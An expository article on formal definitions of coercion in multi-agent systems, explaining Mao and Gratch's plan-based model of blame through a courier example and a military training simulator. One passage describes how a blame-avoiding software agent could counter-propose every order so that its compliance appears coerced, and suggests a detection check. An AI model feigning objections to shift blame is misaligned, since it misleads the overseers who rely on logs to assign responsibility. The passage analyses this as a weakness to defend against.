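# Formal definitions of coercion between agents in multi-agent systems

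## What a definition of coercion must decide

Coercion is, roughly, one agent forcing another to do something. The agent that applies the pressure is the coercer, and the agent under pressure is the target. In a multi-agent system, several programs, sometimes along with people, plan and act in a shared setting. A formal definition of coercion for such a system is a test that an observer can use to decide whether one agent forced another, given a record of what the agents said and did and some knowledge of what each could have done instead. Researchers have written such tests for simulated soldiers under orders, agents that threaten one another, and voting systems.

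A shop leaves its deliveries to two software agents, a dispatcher that assigns jobs and a courier that drives the van. One morning the dispatcher orders the courier to deliver a parcel across the river. The courier replies that the parcel should wait for the afternoon round. The dispatcher repeats the order, the courier accepts, and the van crosses by the toll bridge. The parcel arrives, and the shop gets a bill for the toll. That evening the shop's owner reads the log and wants to know whether the courier had a choice.

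It seems to have had none, since the dispatcher overruled its objection. But suppose an old road also offers a free crossing upstream, slower than the bridge but fast enough, and the dispatcher never mentioned a route. The owner may then reasonably hold that the dispatcher forced the delivery but that the courier was responsible for the toll.

### Four questions

Turning the owner's hunch into a formal definition requires answering four questions: whether the coercer forced an act or an outcome, which of the target's options must be unavailable, whether the target's prior preferences matter, and what baseline the pressure is measured against.

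Act coercion means being forced to perform a given action, while outcome coercion means being forced to bring about a given effect, with no way to avoid it. In *The Social Credit Assignment Problem*, Mao and Gratch (2003) observe that a coercer can force an agent to act without forcing it to achieve any particular outcome of the action. The philosopher Robert Nozick had run into the same difficulty in 1969. He asked whether, if P coerces Q into doing A, and B and C are the only ways of doing A, P has coerced Q into doing whichever of the two Q picks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, he set the question aside without much comment, and almost everyone after him continued to tie coercion to a specific action. Designers of agents can't set it aside as easily, because an order to a program often leaves open how to carry it out.

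An option can be unavailable because it is impossible or because no sensible agent would take it. The old road may be under water, so that no van can pass, or it may be open but so slow that the parcel would spoil on the way. Ordinary coercion mostly involves the second kind of unavailability. A robber's victim, for example, can physically keep the wallet. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when an open option stops counting. For Mark Fowler it stops when taking it would go against practical reason, and for Serena Olsaretti when it is not acceptable to the agent. Alan Wertheimer asks whether the target has any reasonable choice but to give in, which depends on the demand as well as the threat. The threat of a beating might leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, yet still leave them a reasonable choice not to commit murder. All of these tests require a judgment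 of what is reasonable or acceptable, which is hard to program. Counting the options that an agent can physically execute is far easier, but a definition based only on that count would not classify the robbery as coercion.

A definition must also decide whether the target's prior will matters. Suppose the courier had already been planning to cross the river that morning when the same order arrives. The courier accepts, and the van makes the same trip. *Evaluating Social Causality and Responsibility Models* (Mao and Gratch, 2005) treats this as a voluntary act, because although the command creates a duty to obey, an agent that is willing anyway acts without coercion. An example on the other side is a bouncer who can remove a patron from a bar whether she likes it or not. If she walks out because he threatens to remove her, her walking is arguably no more voluntary than being carried, since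 her decision makes no difference to where she ends up. On this reasoning, it may matter little whether she already wanted to leave. The philosopher Scott Anderson, for one, locates coercion in the coercer's power to enforce a decision, and an account of that kind depends much less on the target's wishes.

Whether a proposal puts pressure on its target also depends on the situation it is compared with, called the baseline. A threat is a proposal to make the target worse off than the baseline unless it complies, and an offer is a proposal to make it better off than the baseline if it does. Suppose the dispatcher tells the courier that it will get no jobs tomorrow unless it crosses now. This is a threat if the courier normally gets ten jobs a day, but the same words may be an offer if it normally gets none. Most philosophers of coercion since Nozick have argued about how to set the baseline.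 A definition can also do without one. *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions* (2012) gives the fullest version of Mao and Gratch's plan-based model, which infers coercion from the structure of the agents' plans. None of the 27 predicates listed for the model represents a penalty or a baseline. The pressure comes from rank. A superior's order creates an obligation, so the model does not need to represent what happens to agents who refuse.

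### Force, and choices under pressure

None of these questions would arise in the same way if the dispatcher had taken over the steering by remote control, because the courier would then have done nothing. Mao and Gratch exclude such cases, giving the example of pushing someone's hand so that it pulls the trigger of a gun. By coercion they mean the psychological kind, which works through the target's state of mind. Nozick restricted his analysis similarly, and *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines coercion between language-model agents as a change to the target's incentives rather than physical forcing.

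Some philosophers think the separation between direct force and threats is artificial. A prison holds its inmates with both walls and penalties for escape, and it would be odd to say that only the penalties coerce. Direct force is usually much better for preventing an action than for making someone perform a specific one. The objection has some relevance to software, where an agent that controls another's permissions may be able to revoke them as easily as threaten to. The plan-based model partly includes direct force, since an agent that blocks the target's alternatives counts as a coercer.

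When the pressure works through the target's mind, the target still chooses. Someone who hands over a wallet on hearing "your money or your life" has decided, unwillingly, to do it to stay alive. Mao and Gratch make this a rule of their model, in which coercion entails intention. Aquinas held that acting from fear of threatened violence does not make the act involuntary, and Hobbes thought that agreements extorted by fear were valid. Olsaretti would deny that the victim acts voluntarily, because there was no acceptable alternative, but she too describes the act as a choice. The main dissenter is Harry Frankfurt, who held that a threat is coercive only if it arouses a desire so strong that it moves the victim whether or not he thinks it reasonable to comply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records few others who make that a necessary condition.

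An owner who finds in the log that the courier intended to make the delivery therefore cannot tell from this whether it was coerced, because a coerced courier would have intended it too. The owner also needs to know when the courier formed the intention. A prior intention, one that the target had before it accepted the demand, is evidence that nobody had to force it, whereas an intention that appears only afterwards is consistent with coercion.

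### Agents, actions and plans

"Intention" has a fairly exact meaning in this field. Many designers describe an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions, a scheme that comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people reason about what to do. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, for instance that the old road is open. Desires are the states it would like to bring about, and they can conflict, as when the courier wants both to save money and to finish early. An intention is something the agent has committed to. Once the courier has settled on the bridge, it drives there without comparing the two routes again at every corner.

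An observer usually cannot see these directly in another agent. It has to infer them from what the agent says and does, and from what the observer knows about who gives orders to whom. Two observers with different knowledge can therefore reach different verdicts on the same delivery. Mao and Gratch's model accepts this by assigning every judgment to a particular perceiver.

The other thing the observer needs is a description of what the agents could have done. The plan-based model takes its format for actions from STRIPS, a scheme for automated planning published in 1971. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Handing over a parcel has the precondition that the van is at the customer's door and the effect that the customer has the parcel. A primitive action is one that an agent can execute directly. An abstract action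 is one that it carries out by way of more specific actions, and those may be abstract in their turn, so that a plan has the shape of a tree. The courier's tree is small:

- Deliver the parcel (abstract, decision node)
  - Go by the toll bridge (abstract, non-decision node)
    - Drive to the bridge
    - Pay the toll (effect: the shop owes money)
    - Drive on to the customer
    - Hand over the parcel (effect: the customer has it)
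  - Go by the old road (abstract, non-decision node)
    - Drive along the old road (precondition: the road is open)
    - Hand over the parcel (effect: the customer has it)

A decision node is an abstract action that an agent can carry out in more than one way, so it must choose. "Deliver the parcel" is a decision node because the courier has to pick a route. An agent can carry out a non-decision node in only one way. For example, once the courier is going by the toll bridge, it performs every step on that branch.

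A program could use the tree to check the owner's hunch. Both branches end with the customer holding the parcel, but only the branch that crosses the bridge incurs a toll. An order to deliver the parcel therefore lets the courier avoid the toll, while an order to go by the bridge does not. The courier's options also depend on each branch's preconditions. If the old road floods, the tree still has two branches, but the courier can execute only one.

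Mao and Gratch add two kinds of information to such a tree. Each action has a performer, the agent able to carry it out (here the courier), and an authority, the agent whose permission it needs (here the dispatcher). Each effect has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is from some agent's point of view. The owner would give the toll a negative utility, which triggers the search for someone to blame.

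### The psychology of blame, and why anyone wanted to compute it

Mao and Gratch's plan-based model takes its notion of coercion from attribution theory, the part of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour and hold one another responsible for it. According to Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, Shaver's *Dimensions of Responsibility* (1985) makes responsibility depend on five elements: whether the person caused the harm, foresaw it, intended it, acted freely (without coercion, for example) and appreciated that the act was wrong. Mao and Gratch keep four of these. They use cause and coercion to determine who is responsible, and foresight and intention to determine how responsible they are. From another psychologist, Bernard Weiner, they take the point that a person can intend an act without intending all its consequences. Soldiers who open fire,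 for example, intend to shoot but may not intend to give away their position. In Weiner's account, the intended outcome counts most towards responsibility. Mao and Gratch apply the same distinction between acts and outcomes to coercion, separating act coercion from outcome coercion.

Shaver's theory does not entirely fit Mao and Gratch's purpose. They want a descriptive model, one that succeeds if it agrees with everyday judgments, whereas Guglielmo points out that Shaver's theory was meant to be prescriptive. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, quotes Shaver as claiming only that judgments which depart from his model are more likely to involve errors. Alicke himself thinks that people often work backwards, first disliking someone and then exaggerating how much control that person had. He also separates control over one's behaviour from control over its consequences,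 so the distinction between act and outcome has support outside Weiner. Showing that ordinary observers weigh coercion as Mao and Gratch's model does requires experiments with people, which they went on to run.

Mao and Gratch wanted a program that could assign credit and blame because they were working on the Mission Rehearsal Exercise, a training simulator in which a student plays a lieutenant and gives orders to virtual soldiers. When something goes wrong, the soldiers should react as people would, with anger at the right person, and the system should later be able to explain to the student who deserved the credit or blame. The same judgments could help a planning program work out which agents have the power to change things, or help a conversational agent deflect blame in a negotiation. Attribution theory was too loosely worded for these uses because it relied on terms such as "freedom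 of choice", which a program cannot look up. Mao and Gratch wanted their program to work from plans and a log of who said what, and to rely on as little else as possible.

Mao and Gratch report that an earlier version of the simulator used a simpler method, blaming whichever agent directly produced the bad outcome, which in an army tends to be a subordinate following orders. A slightly more sophisticated program could blame the highest authority involved. In the shop example, that program would blame the dispatcher for the toll even if the old road was open and the courier was free to choose the route.

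## How an opposed order shows coercion to act

Neither blaming the agent that produced the outcome nor blaming the highest authority involves checking whether one agent forced another. To check this, a program has to work from what the agents said to each other. Mao and Gratch demonstrate their method on a seven-line conversation from an actual run of the Mission Rehearsal Exercise. The method infers act coercion twice, and one of these conclusions fits ordinary judgment well, while the other is harder to defend.

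### The order to split the troop

The student plays a lieutenant leading a troop to reinforce another unit on a peacekeeping mission. On the way, one of the troop's vehicles seriously injures a boy. His mother and a medic are at the scene, a crowd is gathering, and the lieutenant has to decide whether to press on or stay and help. In this run, the student splits the troop by ordering his sergeant, a virtual character, to send two of the four squads ahead.

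The sergeant calls this a bad idea because it would split their forces, and recommends sending one squad to scout the route instead. The student repeats the order without answering the objection. The sergeant gives way, saying "Against my recommendation, sir," and orders a squad leader, Lopez, to take two squads to the other unit. Lopez says "Yes, sir" and tells the squads to mount up.

Before the coercion rules apply, another part of the system turns each line into a speech act, a record of what the speaker did by saying it. The model has six kinds: inform, request, order, accept, reject and counter-propose. This step loses some of what a human listener would hear. The sergeant's "bad idea" is recorded as information that sending two squads will fracture the unit, and "Against my recommendation, sir" as a plain acceptance. The record shows his reluctance only in the counter-proposal.

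An observer derives thirteen beliefs from the seven speech acts. Mao and Gratch treat the sergeant as the observer, so some of the beliefs are about his own position.

| Speech act | Belief that the observer derives | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The lieutenant orders the sergeant to send two squads | 1. The lieutenant intends the sergeant to send two squads | D5 |
| | 2. The sergeant has an obligation to the lieutenant to send them | D6 |
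| The sergeant informs him that this will fracture the unit | 3. The sergeant knows that it will | D1 |
| | 4. The lieutenant knows that it will | D2 |
| The sergeant counter-proposes sending one squad | 5. The sergeant knows that one squad and two squads are alternatives | D12 |
| | 6. The lieutenant knows that they are alternatives | D13 |
| | 7. The sergeant does not intend to send two squads | D14 |
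| | 8. The sergeant wants to send one squad | D15 |
| The lieutenant repeats the order | 9. The lieutenant does not intend the sergeant to send one squad | D17 |
| The sergeant accepts | 10. The lieutenant coerces the sergeant to send two squads | D10 |
| The sergeant orders Lopez to move two squads forward | 11. The sergeant intends Lopez to move them | D5 |
| | 12. Lopez has an obligation to the sergeant to move them | D6 |
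| Lopez accepts | 13. The sergeant coerces Lopez to move two squads forward | D9 |

Nobody makes a request in this conversation, so two of the rules for speakers, D3 and D16, do not apply. Under D3, a request shows that the speaker wants something, whereas an order shows that the speaker intends it (D5). Under D16, the counterpart of D17 for requests, a speaker who knows of an alternative and still requests the original act does not intend the alternative.

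Mao and Gratch derive belief 10 from the obligation that the first order created, the unwillingness that the counter-proposal revealed, and the acceptance. The lieutenant's second order shows only what he himself intended. If he had instead answered "Your call, Sergeant", and the sergeant, on reflection, had agreed to send two squads after all, the record would still contain all three. None of the six speech acts withdraws an order, so the observer would have to learn in some other way that the obligation had lapsed.

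### Two rules for concluding that someone was forced

The rules most important for coercion concern obligations and the hearer's response. In the formulas, s is the speaker, h is the hearer, p is the act, and t1, t2 and so on are times. ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∃t means "there is a time t", and what follows ⇒ is what the observer may conclude.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | request(s, h, p, t1) ∧ superior(s, h) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ etc ⇒ obligation(h, p, s, t2) | A superior's request obliges the hearer |
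| D6 | order(s, h, p, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ etc ⇒ obligation(h, p, s, t2) | An order obliges the hearer |
| D7 | ¬obligation(h, p, s, t1) ∧ accept(h, p, t2) ∧ t1 < t2 < t3 ∧ etc ⇒ intend(h, p, t3) | A hearer who accepts without being under an obligation intends the act |
| D8 | want(h, p, t1) ∧ accept(h, p, t2) ∧ t1 < t2 < t3 ∧ etc ⇒ intend(h, p, t3) | A hearer who wants the act and accepts it intends it |
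| D9 | ¬∃t1 (t1 < t3 ∧ intend(h, p, t1)) ∧ accept(h, p, t3) ∧ obligation(h, p, s, t2) ∧ t2 < t3 < t4 ∧ etc ⇒ coerce(s, h, p, t4) | If a hearer with no sign of a prior intention accepts an obligation, the speaker coerces the hearer |
| D10 | ¬intend(h, p, t1) ∧ accept(h, p, t3) ∧ obligation(h, p, s, t2) ∧ t1 < t3 ∧ t2 < t3 < t4 ∧ etc ⇒ coerce(s, h, p, t4) | If a hearer known to be unwilling accepts an obligation, the speaker coerces the hearer |
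| D11 | reject(h, p, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ etc ⇒ ¬intend(h, p, t2) | A hearer who refuses does not intend the act |
| D14 | counter-propose(h, p, q, s, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ etc ⇒ ¬intend(h, p, t2) | A hearer who proposes q instead of p does not intend p |

The condition "etc" means that nothing contradicts the conclusion. It makes every rule a default, which an observer follows until it learns of a contradiction.

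All the pressure in D9 and D10 comes from the obligation. D4 checks the speaker's rank because anyone can make a request, while D6 does not because in the model only a superior can successfully give an order. An obligation records who created it, and D9 and D10 identify that agent as the coercer. The same exchange can therefore be coercion or not, depending on the speaker's rank. If another sergeant asks Lopez for two squads and he agrees, D7 applies and he intends to send them. If his own sergeant asks, D4 creates an obligation, and his agreement counts as coercion under D9.

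This also limits what the rules can detect. They would not classify a robbery as coercion unless the observer considered the robber the victim's superior. Without an obligation, D7 applies, and the result is that the victim is judged to have intended to hand over the money. Mao and Gratch wrote in 2005 that obligations can also come from an assigned role, but in the 2012 model only D4 and D6 create them.

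The sergeant falls under D10 because he proposed something else before he gave in. If he had only warned that the unit would fracture, the observer would have learned what the sergeant knew but nothing about his willingness, and he would have fallen under D9 with Lopez. If he had refused outright and then complied, he would have fallen under D10 by way of D11. Mao and Gratch say that D9 gives evidence of coercion and D10 gives clear evidence of it. Yet both rules add the same statement, coerce(s, h, p, t4), to the observer's beliefs. The statement has no term for how clear the evidence is, so the observer's conclusions about coercion don't distinguish the sergeant's case from Lopez's.

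Tomai and Forbus (2008), in *Using Qualitative Reasoning for the Attribution of Moral Responsibility*, object to these yes-or-no values because attribution theory describes coercion as a matter of degree. In their model, coercion is a quantity that can be greater or smaller without an exact value. A target who is known not to have intended the act before the order suffers more coercion than one whose earlier intention is unknown. This restores the difference between the sergeant and Lopez, though an observer still can't tell how large it is.

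Taken literally, the formulas make the opening condition of D9 stronger than that of D10. D9 requires that the hearer did not intend the act at any earlier time, while D10 requires only that there was some earlier time at which the hearer did not intend it. Every case that satisfied D9 would then also satisfy D10, and Lopez's "Yes, sir" would be clear evidence of coercion after all. Mao and Gratch evidently mean D9 for an observer who has found no evidence of willingness, and D10 for one who has found evidence of unwillingness. They call their notation semi-formal and say that they do not prove theorems with it. They implemented the model mainly as a production system, a program that applies a rule whenever its stored facts match the rule's conditions. Such programs commonly treat a fact as absent when they fail to find it, and on that reading a case can satisfy D9 without satisfying D10.

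The version of the model that Mao and Gratch published at a conference in 2003 had no test for prior intention. It treated a hearer who accepted an act that a superior wanted as coerced, unless the observer already believed otherwise. The sergeant's objection did not change that conclusion. By 2005 the rule required an obligation and no sign that the target had intended the act beforehand.

### Why it matters when the target formed the intention

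An observer who looks at the sergeant after he has given in will find that he intends to send two squads. Rule C26 states this in general:

coerce(y, x, p, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ etc ⇒ intend(x, p, t2)

If y coerces x to do p, then x afterwards intends p. Mao and Gratch (2003), in *The Social Credit Assignment Problem (Extended Version)*, concede in a footnote that this is not quite the usual sense of "intention", because it covers agents acting under coercion. They cite Shaver, among others, in support of this usage.

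C26 would make D9 unworkable if D9 had no time limit. Suppose D9 required that the target never intend the act, before or after accepting. The observer finds no intention in Lopez and concludes that the sergeant coerced him. By C26, Lopez now intends the act. The condition is then false, so the observer has to withdraw the conclusion, and with it the reason for believing that Lopez intends the act. The time limit prevents this loop because only an intention from before the acceptance counts against coercion, and C26 produces intentions only after it. Likewise, the record can show without contradiction that the sergeant is unwilling when he makes his counter-proposal and intends the act once he has accepted it.

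The order might have been a better cut-off than the acceptance. If Lopez hears the order, decides to obey, and starts looking for a route before saying anything, an observer can infer from his behaviour that he had the intention before he accepted. D9 then no longer applies, even though the order produced the intention. Tomai and Forbus avoid the problem by checking what the target intended when the order came.

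Coercion has the opposite effect on what an observer may infer about outcomes. Normally, someone who intends an act intends it for the sake of something it brings about. Three rules express this, and each applies only if nobody coerced the agent into the act:

- **C3:** intend(x, do(z, A), t1) ∧ ¬∃y coerce(y, x, A, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ etc ⇒ ∃e (e ∈ effect(A) ∧ intend(x, e, t2)). An agent that freely intends an act intends at least one of its effects.
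- **C4:** If an agent freely intends act A and does not intend its alternative B, and B has all the effects of A and more, then there is at least one extra effect of B that the agent does not intend.
- **C5:** If an agent freely intends A and does not intend its alternative B, and A has all the effects of B and more, then there is at least one extra effect of A that the agent does intend.

In C3, x is the agent whose intention is in question and z is whoever performs the act, so the rule also covers a lieutenant who intends his sergeant to do something. C4 and C5 have the same form as C3 but add the comparison between A and B.

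Mao and Gratch apply C5 to the lieutenant, who intends to have two squads sent (belief 1) and does not intend to have one sent (belief 9). Either choice supports the other unit, but sending two squads also fractures the troop. Since nobody coerced the lieutenant, the observer concludes that he intended the fracture. This conclusion follows only if the observer counts just the two effects that matter to the sergeant, the support and the fracture. The full plan also includes effects specific to sending one squad, such as the troop staying whole. If the observer counts these too, neither option has all the effects of the other. The observer can then conclude only that the lieutenant intended some effect specific to sending two squads, or did not intend some effect specific to sending one, or both.

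Even so, C5 seems to count too many effects as intended. Suppose the courier is free to choose its route and takes the toll bridge rather than the old road. Under C5, it intended the shop to owe money, because the debt is the only effect that the old road lacks. The courier much more likely wanted to save time, but the plan does not list an earlier arrival as an effect. C5 is reliable only when the plan includes every effect the agent might have wanted.

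C3 to C5 do not apply to a coerced agent. If a dispatcher overrules the courier and sends it over the bridge, the courier intends to cross (C26), but the observer can't infer from this that it intended the debt. This protection matters more for the sergeant. An observer who treated his eventual intention as freely formed could use C5 to conclude that he meant to fracture the unit, which he had warned against. The rules leave open whether he intended this, since an agent can be forced into an act and still welcome one of its effects.

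C26 partly undoes this protection because it applies to any proposition, including one about an outcome, whereas the 2003 axiom it came from applies only to acts. If the observer also concludes from the plan that the lieutenant forced the sergeant to fracture the unit, then by C26 the sergeant intended to fracture it. Mao and Gratch do not draw that conclusion in their example, and limiting C26 to acts would prevent it.

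### When obedience is enough

Lopez's case is harder to accept. He gets an order, says "Yes, sir" and carries it out, and the observer concludes that his sergeant coerced him. Nothing in the conversation suggests that he minded. The conclusion would be the same if he had said nothing, because Mao and Gratch allow an agent to accept an order by carrying it out. In an organisation that runs on orders, most ordinary work would therefore count as coerced under D9. A courier that accepts a hundred jobs from its dispatcher would count as coerced a hundred times, so the label would do little to help an owner find the one delivery in the log that went wrong.

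D9 still has some merit, because Lopez was not free to decline, whatever he thought of the order. Subordinates often keep quiet about their doubts, and those with most to fear from a superior may be the least likely to object. If coercion required an objection, they would count as volunteers. D9 is a reasonable presumption for an observer that knows nothing about the target's wishes and needs to decide whose conduct to examine, but it is much less convincing as a definition of coercion. The graded model has the same problem, because Tomai and Forbus infer some coercion from any command by an authority, though it does let an observer rank Lopez's coercion below the sergeant's.

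D10 is more selective, but it relies on the target's honesty, because Mao and Gratch assume that the agents in a conversation say what they believe. A software agent built to avoid blame could exploit this by making a counter-proposal to every order, including orders it is willing to carry out. Each counter-proposal shows unwillingness under D14, so each acceptance that follows shows clear coercion under D10. An observer would need a way to tell real objections from routine ones, such as checking whether the agent behaves differently when its proposals succeed.

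The rules also do not handle a target's change of mind well. Suppose the lieutenant had answered the sergeant's objection with a good argument, that the other unit was under fire and one squad would not be enough, and the sergeant had replied, "You're right, sir." The record would again show an obligation, a counter-proposal and an acceptance. The argument would count as information, from which the observer may conclude that both men know about the danger, but not that the sergeant now favours sending two squads. Unless the observer has some other reason to believe that, D10 gives the same result as if the sergeant had been overruled.

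### The willing target

In prose, Mao and Gratch treat willing obedience as voluntary. Their formula for D9 differs slightly because it tests whether the target intended the act, and their model distinguishes intending from wanting. A target who wanted to do something but had not yet decided to do it could therefore count as coerced under the formula.

A small change to the sergeant's conversation produces such a case. He proposes sending one squad, and this time the lieutenant gives in and orders him to do it. The sergeant says, "Yes, sir." By D15, he wanted to send one squad, and by D8, his acceptance shows that he now intends to. The order also obliges him to do so, and there is no sign that he intended to before he accepted it. D9 therefore applies as well, and the observer concludes that the lieutenant coerced the sergeant into doing what the sergeant had proposed.

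On the rules as written, the "etc" condition, which stops a rule when something contradicts its conclusion, does not prevent D8 and D9 from both applying. In the 2003 conference version, Mao and Gratch write the condition out in full for coercion, requiring that the observer has not, in the meantime, come to believe that the target was not coerced. Nothing in D1 to D17 produces that belief from the fact that the target wanted the act. The intention that D8 produces does not contradict coercion either, because C26 leads from coercion to the same intention.

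An observer could still use "etc" to stop D9 from applying if it already believed, separately, that willing agents are never coerced. The prose says this, and a designer could supply it as a rule. A simpler fix would be to change D9 so that it applies only when there is no sign that the target intended or wanted the act. With that change, the sergeant who gets his own way is no longer coerced, while Lopez still is.

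The case of a target that had already decided on the act is easier, because D9 does not apply if the observer knows of the decision. A courier that had already decided but told no one would still count as coerced.

Old intentions cause a further problem for agents that run for a long time. The formula specifies when the target intended the act, but not which occasion the act belongs to. If a courier intended to cross the river last Tuesday, it has intended to cross at some earlier time, so D9, taken literally, can never apply to its crossings again. This hardly matters in a training exercise with a single episode, but a program that reads months of delivery logs would have to attach each intention to a particular job.

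The rules do worst with a target who had no intention beforehand but would have agreed if merely asked. Lopez may be such a person. If another squad leader had asked him for help, he might have readily sent the same two squads, in which case his sergeant's rank made no difference. D9 still counts him as coerced, because the model doesn't test what he would have done without the order. An observer could try to test this by looking at how he had answered similar requests from people who had no authority over him.

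## How remaining options decide whether an outcome is coerced

Using the rules for orders and replies, the observer concluded that the lieutenant coerced the sergeant into an act, sending two squads. The sergeant, though, complained about an effect of that act, the splitting of the unit. Mao and Gratch wrote in 2005 that whether an effect is coerced depends on whether the pressure truly constrains the agent's freedom to avoid it. The observer can't tell this from the conversation alone and has to check the plan to see which ways of obeying the order were open.

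### Two orders to the same sergeant

The troop's plan offers two ways of supporting the other unit, called 1-6. Mao and Gratch spelled out the important effects action by action in 2003:

- Support unit 1-6 (decision node)
  - Send one squad (non-decision node)
    - One squad forward (effect: the route is secure)
    - Remaining squads forward (effects: 1-6 has support, the unit is whole)
  - Send two squads (non-decision node)
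    - Two squads forward (effects: 1-6 has support, the unit is fractured)
    - Remaining squads forward

The squad leaders carry out the primitive actions at the bottom, on the sergeant's authority. An agent that carries out a non-decision node performs all of its parts, so the observer combines their effects. Sending one squad has the effects {route secure, 1-6 supported, unit whole}, and sending two has {1-6 supported, unit fractured}.

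The lieutenant's actual order was to send two squads. The plan contains only one way to obey it, which fractures the unit, so the fracture is a coerced outcome.

Suppose he had said only "Support unit 1-6." (In the published plan the lieutenant performs this top action himself, so he would be handing the sergeant a decision of his own.) The sergeant can now obey by either branch. The observer keeps only the effects that both branches share:

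{route secure, 1-6 supported, unit whole} ∩ {1-6 supported, unit fractured} = {1-6 supported}

| Order | Ways to obey | Coerced outcomes | Outcomes that depend on the sergeant's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Send two squads" | One | 1-6 supported, unit fractured | None |
| "Support unit 1-6" | Two | 1-6 supported | Route secure, unit whole, unit fractured |

If the sergeant chose two squads under the looser order, the same vehicles would leave and the unit would split in the same way, but he could no longer claim that the lieutenant made him split it.

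In their 2003 example, Mao and Gratch compare only two effects, the support and the fracture. Including more effects would not change the result for the fracture, because whether an effect belongs to an intersection depends on that effect alone. This makes the test more robust than rule C5, which is used to infer what the lieutenant intended, because one extra effect in the plan could invalidate C5's conclusion.

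### Definite and indefinite effects

Real plans have nested choices, so Mao and Gratch define definite and indefinite effects recursively, starting from primitive actions. A definite effect follows however the agent carries out the action, while an indefinite effect follows from only some ways of carrying it out. In the definitions, the aᵢ are the parts of a non-decision node or the choices at a decision node.

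| Action A | Definite effects, effect(A) | Indefinite effects, indefinite-effect(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive action | All effects of A | None |
| Non-decision node | ⋃ effect(aᵢ) | ⋃ indefinite-effect(aᵢ) |
| Decision node | ⋂ effect(aᵢ) | ⋃ (effect(aᵢ) ∪ indefinite-effect(aᵢ)) − ⋂ effect(aᵢ) |

So the observer takes a union over parts, because the agent performs all of them, and an intersection over choices, because the agent performs only one. The last cell contains everything that could follow from some choice but does not follow from every choice.

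Adding a choice to the troop's plan shows why indefinite effects have to travel up the tree. Suppose the two squads can go round the town or through it, and going through it alarms the residents. Alarm is an indefinite effect of moving the two squads forward, and the union passes it up to "send two squads", whose definite effects are still the support and the fracture. An order to send two squads therefore forces the fracture but not the alarm. One level higher, at "support unit 1-6", both the fracture and the alarm are indefinite.

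These definitions depend a good deal on how the designer labels the effects. Suppose the courier has to cross the river, by toll bridge or old road, and then park in a paid bay. If the designer labels both charges "the shop owes money", that effect is indefinite for the crossing and definite for the whole job. The rules in the next table then imply that the dispatcher both did and did not coerce the courier into putting the shop in debt. Separate labels for the toll and the parking fee remove the contradiction, but separate labels can also hide coercion. Suppose the only two crossings are toll bridges with different owners, and the plan lists a debt to the north company on one branch and a debt to the south company on the other. The branches share no debt, so the observer would conclude that the dispatcher had forced no debt on anyone, although the courier could not have crossed for free.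 The plan needs the general effect, "the shop owes a toll", alongside the specific ones.

A union of effects includes every effect that any step produces, even if a later step reverses it. If the courier opens a gate and shuts it behind the van, "the gate is open" still counts as a definite effect of the trip.

### From a coerced act to a coerced outcome

Rules C12 to C17 use these sets to determine whether an outcome is coerced. In the formulas, y is the coercer, x is the target, A and B are actions, and e is an effect.

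| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| C12 | coerce(y, x, A, t1) ∧ primitive(A) ∧ e ∈ effect(A) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ etc ⇒ coerce(y, x, e, t2) | Coercing a primitive action coerces all its effects |
| C13 | coerce(y, x, A, t1) ∧ and-node(A) ∧ B ∈ subaction(A) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ etc ⇒ coerce(y, x, B, t2) | Coercing a non-decision node coerces each of its parts |
| C14 | coerce(y, x, A, t1) ∧ and-node(A) ∧ e ∈ effect(A) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ etc ⇒ coerce(y, x, e, t2) | Coercing a non-decision node coerces its definite effects |
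| C15 | coerce(y, x, A, t1) ∧ or-node(A) ∧ B ∈ choice(A) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ etc ⇒ ¬coerce(y, x, B, t2) | Coercing a decision node does not coerce any one of the choices |
| C16 | coerce(y, x, A, t1) ∧ or-node(A) ∧ e ∈ effect(A) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ etc ⇒ coerce(y, x, e, t2) | Coercing a decision node coerces its definite effects |
| C17 | coerce(y, x, A, t1) ∧ or-node(A) ∧ e ∈ indefinite-effect(A) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ etc ⇒ ¬coerce(y, x, e, t2) | Coercing a decision node does not coerce its indefinite effects |

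C15 and C17 are the only two of the six that let the observer conclude that the coercer did not force something, which is stronger than finding no evidence that he did. C15 also answers the question that Nozick set aside, because it implies that a coercer who forces A has forced neither of the two ways of doing A. C16 implies that he has forced whatever the two ways have in common.

In the sergeant's case, the observer starts from belief 10, that the lieutenant coerced the sergeant into sending two squads. C13 implies that the lieutenant also coerced him into moving two squads forward and moving the rest. C14 implies that the lieutenant coerced him into supporting unit 1-6 and fracturing his own unit. The sergeant in turn coerced the squad leader, Lopez, into moving the two squads. Since this is a primitive action, C12 implies that he also coerced Lopez into fracturing the unit.

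Some of these conclusions are odd because C13 carries the target's name down the tree without checking who performs each part. In the plan, squad leaders move the squads forward, so the observer concludes that the lieutenant forced the sergeant to do something that only Lopez and the other squad leaders can do. The lieutenant actually forced the sergeant to get it done.

It is also strange to say that the lieutenant coerced the sergeant to support unit 1-6. Support is a goal of the whole team, and the sergeant's own proposal would have achieved it. The observer considers the sergeant's prior intention when judging the act, but when judging the outcomes it follows C14 and C16, which classify every definite effect as coerced, including effects the target wanted all along. This matters little for blame, since nobody blames a soldier for helping another unit. It matters more for credit, because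 the coercer gets the credit for a coerced outcome.

The rules use the observer's knowledge of the options, whether or not the target knew of them. If the courier had never heard of the old road, the toll would still be an indefinite effect of the delivery, and the observer would treat the courier as having had a choice it did not know about. This is not a problem in the troop's case, because the sergeant proposed the alternative himself.

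Other researchers have since used similar tests of avoidability to define responsibility. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) divides existing definitions into those based on causal relations between agents and an outcome and those based on whether the agents had a strategy to avoid it. C15 to C17 are closer to the strategic definitions. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023), an agent can't be causally responsible for an outcome that occurs under every possible combination of the agents' plans.

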